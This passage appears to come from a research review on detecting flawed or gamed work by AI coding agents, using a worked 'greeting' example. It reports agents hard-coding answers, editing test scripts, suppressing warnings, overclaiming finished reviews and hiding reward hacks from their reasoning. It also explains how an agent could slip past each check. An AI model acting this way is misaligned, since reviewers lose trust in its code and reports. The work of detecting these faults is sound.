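According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that were highly inconsistent with the code. Some described "phantom changes", which the agent never made, while others understated the scope of the work or contained only placeholder text. The 1.7% isn't the overall rate of claims about work the agent hadn't done, because it includes these other problems and excludes any false claims in descriptions with milder inconsistencies. The highly inconsistent pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, though the mismatch may not have caused the whole delay.

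The paper recommends that reviewers check for an empty change, a description too short for the amount of code, and leftover template phrases. These checks are a quick way to find a phantom change, but they wouldn't expose a silenced warning. If an agent adds `//NOSONAR` to `greeting` and writes a paragraph about fixing the null warning, the change isn't empty and the description is long enough.

Claims about testing may be less reliable than claims about the code. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of production sessions (41%) noted overstated or unverifiable validation. With so few reviews, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 58%, even if the sessions were a random sample. Overstatement is the more serious fault, since a claim that nobody can verify may still be true. The 1.7% figure concerns whether a description matches the code, so the two rates don't conflict.

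### What the commit history leaves out

A commit records the edit but not the reason for it. The same `//NOSONAR` comment could come from an agent that was following an instruction, had judged the warning false, or had found no other way to clear the warning. The commit also doesn't show pressure from the surrounding system. For example, Joos and colleagues' CodeCureAgent receives a message strongly urging it to produce a fix when it has five or fewer cycles left.

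Abandoned attempts are missing as well. The agent may have deleted a file, seen the build fail and restored it before opening the pull request. It may also have written careful tests and thrown them away, so the tests in a pull request aren't necessarily the ones the agent relied on when it decided to stop. Milanese and colleagues excluded unmerged work, including attempts that reviewers turned down.

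Even the division between agents and people is approximate. Researchers identify agents from traces such as branch names and co-author lines, so the human group includes some agent work that left no trace. People may also have edited the agents' contributions. Both kinds of mixing tend to make the groups look more alike than they are.

It is even harder to tell whether a suppression was justified, because the evidence is often elsewhere in the program. In the `greeting` example, the answer depended on validation in another part of the application. For the Java study, two people therefore read the code behind about 700 suppressions. Researchers could do the same for agents by taking suppressions by agents and human developers from the same projects and having reviewers, preferably ones who know the code, judge each one without knowing who wrote it.

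## Trials of additional signals

Few teams could read all the code relevant to every change an agent makes, but signals that take less work to check may show which changes need that review. Each signal can be tested on the edits to `greeting`. Edit A raises the "not found" error, edit B adds `//NOSONAR`, edit C returns an empty string and edit D deletes the function. An ideal signal would flag B, C and D but not A. It would also not flag a justified suppression, which has the same text as B but belongs to an application where no unknown id can reach the function.

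### Counting suppressions and protecting the settings

A script can compare a project before and after a change and list each new suppression comment, annotation or configuration entry. A build provides no such list, because the compiler ignores comments. The list would include edit B and every justified suppression, but not edits C or D.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of counting new suppressions. Joos and colleagues inspected 100 of CodeCureAgent's suppressions and judged 81 justified, so a count would have raised about four false alarms for each unjustified suppression. But CodeCureAgent had instructions to suppress false warnings, and a new suppression may be stronger evidence of a silenced warning when an agent has no such instructions.

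An agent could avoid the count by changing a setting that the script doesn't read. One defence is to discard such changes before grading. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for formally verified code. Its grader takes only the text that the agent wrote in marked regions and inserts it into a fresh copy of the project. In a SonarQube project, this would undo a `sonar.skip` entry in the build file, but it wouldn't remove a `//NOSONAR` comment inside the function that the agent had to edit.

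TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` comment helps remove suppressions that are no longer needed, but it can't expose a silenced warning, because it causes no error while the hidden fault remains.

An agent trying to keep the count at zero can write edit C, or a non-null assertion in TypeScript, and the script won't detect either. In the earlier calculation, a shift of this kind cut the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.125. Read-only tests had a similar weakness in *ImpossibleBench*, where models could no longer edit the tests but still gamed them in other ways.

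### Running the same test before and after

If a test fails on the old code and passes on the new, the edit must have changed something the test can detect. Each row below describes a test that calls `greeting` with an unknown id.

| What the test expects | Original code | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "not found" error | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Doesn't compile |
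| Anything except a NullPointerException | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Doesn't compile |
| An empty string | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Doesn't compile |

All three tests expose edits B and D. Only the first also separates A from C correctly, and the third reverses them. All three fail on the original code and pass after some edit, so the change from fail to pass can't show which test has the right oracle. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point about reproduction tests in general. Such a test may cover only one example of a requirement, or depend on a detail of the developers' fix, such as the wording of a message.

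These tests still help select correct patches. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which filtering agents' patches with them substantially raised the share that were correct. But a test counted in that work only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. An agent working on a new problem has no such fix, so it can check only that the test fails on the faulty code.

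*ExecCritic* (2026) uses that weaker condition. A generated test must fail on the unchanged code, and it then stays fixed while the agent revises its patch up to five times. If the agent concludes that the test is wrong or too specific, it may submit the patch unchanged, so it doesn't have to break correct code to pass a bad test.

Correct tests can cause false alarms. In a task on Catch2, a C++ testing library, an agent wrote four tests that correctly failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. But an existing Catch2 test compares the library's whole printed output with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the existing test failed, and *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) had to count the agent's work as unsuccessful.

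For some repairs, a project has no fail-to-pass test. *StatePortal* (2026) studies visible defects in interactive software, like a game object passing through a wall, that existing tests don't detect. Wynter's layering violations are even harder to test for. Moving an import to the right layer shouldn't change what the program does, so an ordinary test of behaviour would pass both before and after a good repair.

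An agent that writes both the code and the test can easily meet the condition. If it has chosen edit C, it can write the test in the last row, show that the test failed before the edit, and present that result as evidence. The test in the first row is useful only if whoever wrote it took the expected result from the specification.

### Comparing the compiled output

Pohle's AgenticTyper checks for changes in behaviour without tests. TypeScript tools *transpile* annotated code into plain JavaScript and drop the type annotations, which have no effect when the program runs. After every edit, a script transpiles the new code and compares the result with the transpiled original. If they differ, the script alerts the agent that it has changed the program's runtime behaviour.

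On a TypeScript version of `greeting`, this comparison would flag edits A, C and D but not B. That is wrong for a bug fix, which has to change behaviour, but it suits Pohle's purpose of adding types to old code that should keep working as before. He plans to rely on the comparison for the first two of three phases. The third phase turns on stricter checks, including null checks, which often require real code changes, so that phase relies on generated tests or manual verification instead.

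Pohle has tried only the first phase so far. On 81,000 lines of code, the agents finished in 20 minutes, versus a working day for an experienced developer, and cost $25. The comparison of runtime behaviour showed no change.

An agent can't easily pass the comparison by deleting code or adding a default value, because both change the output. But repairing a real bug also fails the comparison, so the agent can clear the error only with better types or a suppression. The comparison would therefore work well alongside a suppression count. Where behaviour should stay the same, the comparison would catch edits C and D, and the count would catch B.

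### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures the tests instead of the edit. A tool makes copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that the score leaves out *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original program.

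Suppose an agent has made edit A:

```java
String greeting(int id) {
    User user = findUser(id);
    if (user == null) {
        throw new NotFoundException();
    }
    return "Hello " + user.getName();
}
```

A tool might plant these four faults:

| Planted fault | Test that id 7 gives "Hello Ada" | Test that an unknown id gives "not found" |
|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `!=` | Fails | Fails |
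| `"Hello "` becomes `""` | Fails | Passes |
| The `throw` line becomes `return "";` | Passes | Fails |
| The whole body becomes `return "";` | Fails | Fails |

The original project had no test of `greeting`, so all four mutants would survive, and a reviewer would learn that the passing suite was no evidence about this function. If the agent added only the first test, the third mutant, which is edit C, would still survive. Its survival would show that the tests cannot distinguish edit C from edit A, even though they run the function and pass.

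*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports a trial that used 1,962 mutants of agent-patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The existing tests in the files that the agents touched killed 45.6% of the mutants, the agents' own tests killed 68.1%, and the benchmark's held-out tests killed 77.1%. Each mutant needs another run of the tests, and there were about seven mutants per task on average, so the extra computing time depends mostly on how long the tests take.

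The 68.1% score is compatible with the FeatureArc result, where a pass on the agents' own tests had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, because the two studies concern different faults. An agent revises its work until its tests pass, so the faults that remain are ones its tests can't detect. A tool plants mutants afterwards, so the agent has had no chance to remove the easily detected ones. A high mutation score therefore suggests that the tests will catch later damage to the code, but it is much weaker evidence that the code is correct now.

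Mutation also exposes tests that pass even when the code under test does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a mutant that replaces the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on messages the function had already processed, where the correct result is 0, so the test passed on the mutant. A better test would use unread messages and check that the function marks them as read. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) measures this problem with the *vacuous-test rate*, the share of passing tests that still pass when a stub replaces the real code.

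A mutant can survive for reasons other than weak tests. It may be an unidentified equivalent mutant, or it may change something that the specification leaves undefined. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) therefore includes a procedure for separating mutants that survive because of weak tests from those that survive because of missing, ambiguous or misleading requirements.

Mutation testing measures how sensitive tests are to changes in a program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. An agent told to raise its mutation score could therefore write tests that assert whatever its program currently returns, and these would kill nearly every mutant. This would also work for edit C, because a test that expects an empty string fails when a mutant returns anything else.

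### A verifier that has not seen the builder's work

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier writes better tests than the agent that built the program. They registered two hypotheses and their planned analysis before running the main study. The study covered three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, each with 10 written requirements. Two outside AI models wrote the booking and loans services, including their planted faults. Each of the 46 faults was a small edit that made a correct program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

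Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote new tests without access to the builder's conversation or tests. The verifier was GPT-5.5 in one version and Sonnet 5.5 in the others.

| Author of the tests and what it could read | Planted faults detected, over five runs | Correct programs blocked | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 196 of 230 | 0 of 15 | None |
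| Sonnet verifier, specification | 216 of 230 | 6 of 15 | 67,000 |
| Sonnet verifier, specification and code | 219 of 230 | 6 of 15 | 76,000 |
| Sonnet verifier, specification first, then code | 221 of 230 | 8 of 15 | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5 verifier, specification first, then code | 200 of 230 | 0 of 15 | 70,000 |

The detections and blocks come from a rescoring, because the original test runner had called some tests without their arguments, which made them fail on every program, including correct ones. The registered analysis led to the same conclusions about both hypotheses. The Sonnet verifier that read the specification before the code detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often and 34 equally often (p = 0.006). It detected 13 faults more often than the GPT-5.5 verifier did and none less often.

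The faults that made the difference were in behavior the builder had implemented correctly but tested too narrowly. On the documents service, for example, a repeated payment request must not create a second payment, even if the user has logged in again in between. The builder tested this only within one login session. Its tests missed the two planted faults of this type in all 10 chances, while the verifier's tests caught them in 6. The Sonnet verifiers gave no such benefit on the loans service, where they and the builder all detected the same 14 of 15 faults.

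The result for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence against using a different provider. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, which may differ in ability, and the GPT-5.5 verifier used just over half as many tokens as the Sonnet verifier did for the same task.

The extra detection came with a risk of false alarms. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but a single wrong test can block a release. If a verifier writes 50 tests and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test is about 40%. Most of the wrong tests required something that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the program cannot encode. Finding these gaps before release is still useful, as long as a person decides what the program should do.

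When the verifier found a failure, the builder received the failing input and the requirement that was broken, but not the test. The builder could reject any complaint that contradicted the specification. In one booking run, it correctly diagnosed the faulty test runner and left its code alone. No program became incorrect because of a bad test. This is encouraging, but all 15 of the builder's programs were correct to begin with, so the study doesn't show how a builder responds to a valid complaint about a fault that is hard to fix. In that situation, it might try to satisfy the verifier without fixing the fault.

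On the rescored figures, a pass on the best verifier's tests would have a likelihood ratio of about 12, compared with about 7 for the builder's own tests. Both ratios are for planted faults, so the objection to mutation scores applies here too. A builder's own tests would do much worse on mistakes it has already overlooked, and this study doesn't show how much better the verifier's tests would do on them.

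### Held-out tests, judges and file alarms compared

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) ran three detection methods on the same work. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They received 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the visible tests and the script that ran them, so an agent could easily copy the answers or edit the script. Up to 10 test cases per problem were withheld.

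*Held-out tests.* Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three used a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues count the honest attempts as false positives, which is right for measuring reward hacking, but a user who only cares whether the code is correct would want all 14 flagged. The held-out tests missed three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions, which passed every test because the problem's test cases were too similar.

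*Edits to test files.* On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, this alarm went off for six submissions, all from Gemini and all correct. In five, Gemini had deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the script, although its solution also passed the original version. The alarm missed every submission that contained hard-coded answers, because those agents had not changed the test files.

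Each language-model judge read the problem and the final code and decided whether the code was a real attempt. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. On all the problems, including those with faulty or overly narrow tests, it missed 2 of 12 cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions.

The judges' results look excellent but are based on those 12 cases. People reviewed 27 submissions that some method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that no method flagged would probably not count as a miss. Contest solutions are also short and come with a complete problem statement. A judge reading `greeting` would easily find the suppression comment or the deletion, and could find edit C if it had the specification. To decide whether a suppression was justified, it would have to read every code path that can pass an id to the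 function.

### Judges that read the whole run

An agent's log might contain some of that missing evidence, but judges have done worse on complete runs than on short solutions. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on 517 realistic coding sessions, 249 of which contained no reward hack. An AI model generated the sessions and engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

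These percentages are macro F1 scores, which average a judge's performance on hacked and clean sessions, not the share of hacks caught. On data this evenly divided, random guessing would score about 50%. Comparing sessions helped because the judge could see what normal work looked like. The models had the most trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the code, like edit C, and less with those visible in its form, like edit B.

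*BenchShield* (2026) reports an even worse result. A judge that received the task, the agent's log and the final outcome was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The judge could see what an agent had tried, but it had no record of what the grader had read or how the grader had reached its score, so it could not tell whether the attempt had affected the result.

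Adding a judge as a second stage can reduce false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a system in which rules that need little compute flag suspicious runs and a judge then decides which to keep. The judge is told that most flagged runs are false positives and that its job is to discard those. This saves reviewers time, but the judge cannot recover a hack that the rules missed.

Judges are more accurate on the narrower task of comparing an agent's claims with its log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, first identifies each claim that the log could confirm or contradict, then looks for the evidence. It scored 93% (again macro F1) on 419 of the reports. The same model scored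 about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

In one of their examples of what the detector can catch, an agent changed some database code and reported that the tables would now exist before the program queried them. Its routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment, so the user got the same errors again. Nothing in the log showed that the fix worked. The detector's score may be slightly too high, since the same team defined the types of unfaithful claim, labelled the reports and built the detector. The detector also can't distinguish edit A from edit B if the agent describes them accurately, because "I suppressed the warning" is a faithful report of edit B whether or not the suppression was justified.

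Using a judge's verdict as a training reward can teach a model to evade the judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work once a small model had trained against it.

### What the agent reports about itself

The agent has information that an outside judge must reconstruct, such as whether it tried a repair before adding a comment, but its ordinary reports are an unreliable source for this information. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes trials in which agents had to read a set of files. They left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention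 the unread files.

Errors in agents' final reports mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares these reports with the records of the agents' work. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were contradicted by the records. Although 21 is a small sample, it makes sense to trust admissions more than claims of success, because an admission has a downside for the agent that a claim of success doesn't.

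Developers have tried to train models to admit misbehaviour more often. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 2025 work on *confessions*, in which the model gives its normal answer and then writes a separate account of what it did. Training rewards the account for honesty and the answer for performance, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

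A second method, tested by Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) in *Spilling the Beans*, trains models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned after sabotage tasks, these models were more likely to confess to hidden objectives, even when their instructions pressured them to conceal those objectives. The training had not covered hidden objectives, so some of the honesty had carried over to a new kind of question.

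Both methods change the model that does the work, which could in theory make it worse at the task. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't affect the work.

An honest report of `greeting` would reveal edits B and D. It would reveal C only if the agent knew that an empty string broke the specification, and honesty training can't correct a misreading of the specification. If a team sends the agent back for another attempt after each admission, it penalizes honesty again, which the separate reward was meant to prevent.

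A model's written reasoning cannot safely replace a report. In the coding experiments of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted some code containing a reward hack that they left out of their reasoning or presented there as legitimate.

### What a proof settles

A formal proof can cover every input, not just those someone chose to test, because a proof checker confirms by logic that the code satisfies a written specification. For `greeting`, the specification could require that a known id returns "Hello" and the user's name, and that any other id raises the "not found" error. Of the four edits, only Edit A satisfies it.

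The result still depends on what the agent had to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. With Claude Opus 4.7, the checker accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. The checker had confirmed other properties, such as that each program would finish running. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a named part of a specification, though this slightly understates how many had useful conditions, because these can also appear directly in the code.

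Of the same programs, 1,270 passed an extended set of tests and 370 failed. At least 355 of those 370 had therefore passed the proof checker. A pass from the checker thus has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.04, so when the checker is used in this way, a pass is almost no evidence that the program does its job.

Requiring a proper specification reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification, yet on two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures, and weak specifications could explain others. In one example, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies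 it. For `greeting`, a specification that forbids only null crashes would accept edit C.

An assumption can have the same effect as edit B. Proof systems let programmers declare a fact without proving it, which they need for hardware and outside libraries. If an agent declares that `findUser` never returns null, the checker will accept the original function, which silences the warning without fixing the code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) warns that the proof tool Verus will report no errors even when a proof assumes what it was supposed to establish.

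Assumptions are easier to control than comments, however, because a proof system can list the ones behind each result. Vero's grader accepts only a short list of standard assumptions, and it rejected 368 results for using others in a benchmark with 2,705 specifications. Many of the rejected claims may have been true. The most common reason for rejection was that the agent had let the compiler evaluate a claim instead of proving it, which is legitimate in other settings.

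Unlike the other signals, proof can also settle whether a suppression is justified. A programmer can replace the assumption with a condition that every caller must meet, in this case that the id belongs to a known user. The checker then examines each call, and the proof succeeds if the earlier validation covers every route. It will fail if a colleague later removes that validation.

Having agents prove their code correct is expensive. In Vero, agents had to write both code and proofs for 43 projects, and the strongest agent fully completed 27, at about $106 each. People also spent several hours to a few days per project preparing and reviewing the specification and other fixed parts. Vero lets an agent submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But a proof can't reveal that a consistent specification describes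 something the user doesn't want.

### The signals against the four edits

The entries below follow from how each signal works in the `greeting` example, before any agent has adapted to that signal. The right answer is "alarm" for edits B, C and D, and "quiet" for edit A and the justified suppression.

| Signal | Edit A: genuine fix | Edit B: suppression | Edit C: wrong default | Edit D: deletion | Justified suppression |
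|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of new suppressions | Quiet | Alarm | Quiet | Quiet | Alarm |
| Settings the agent can't change | Quiet | Quiet for a comment, alarm for a changed setting | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet for a comment |
| `@ts-expect-error` (TypeScript version) | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet until the compiler error goes |
| Before-and-after test that expects "not found" | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm if the test calls `greeting` directly |
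| Comparison of compiled output | Alarm | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Mutation testing, with no test of `greeting` | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet, with no code left to mutate | Alarm |
| Tests from a separate verifier | Usually quiet | Alarm if they try an unknown id | Alarm if they try an unknown id | Alarm | Alarm if they call `greeting` directly with an unknown id |
| Judge with the edit and the specification | Usually quiet | Probably alarm | Probably alarm | Probably alarm | Uncertain without the calling code |
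| Honest self-report | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm only if the agent knows the default is wrong | Alarm | Quiet if the agent has checked the callers |
| Proof of the full specification | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet if the proof covers every caller |
| Proof that only rules out null crashes | Quiet | Alarm, unless the agent assumes the null away | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet if the proof covers every caller |
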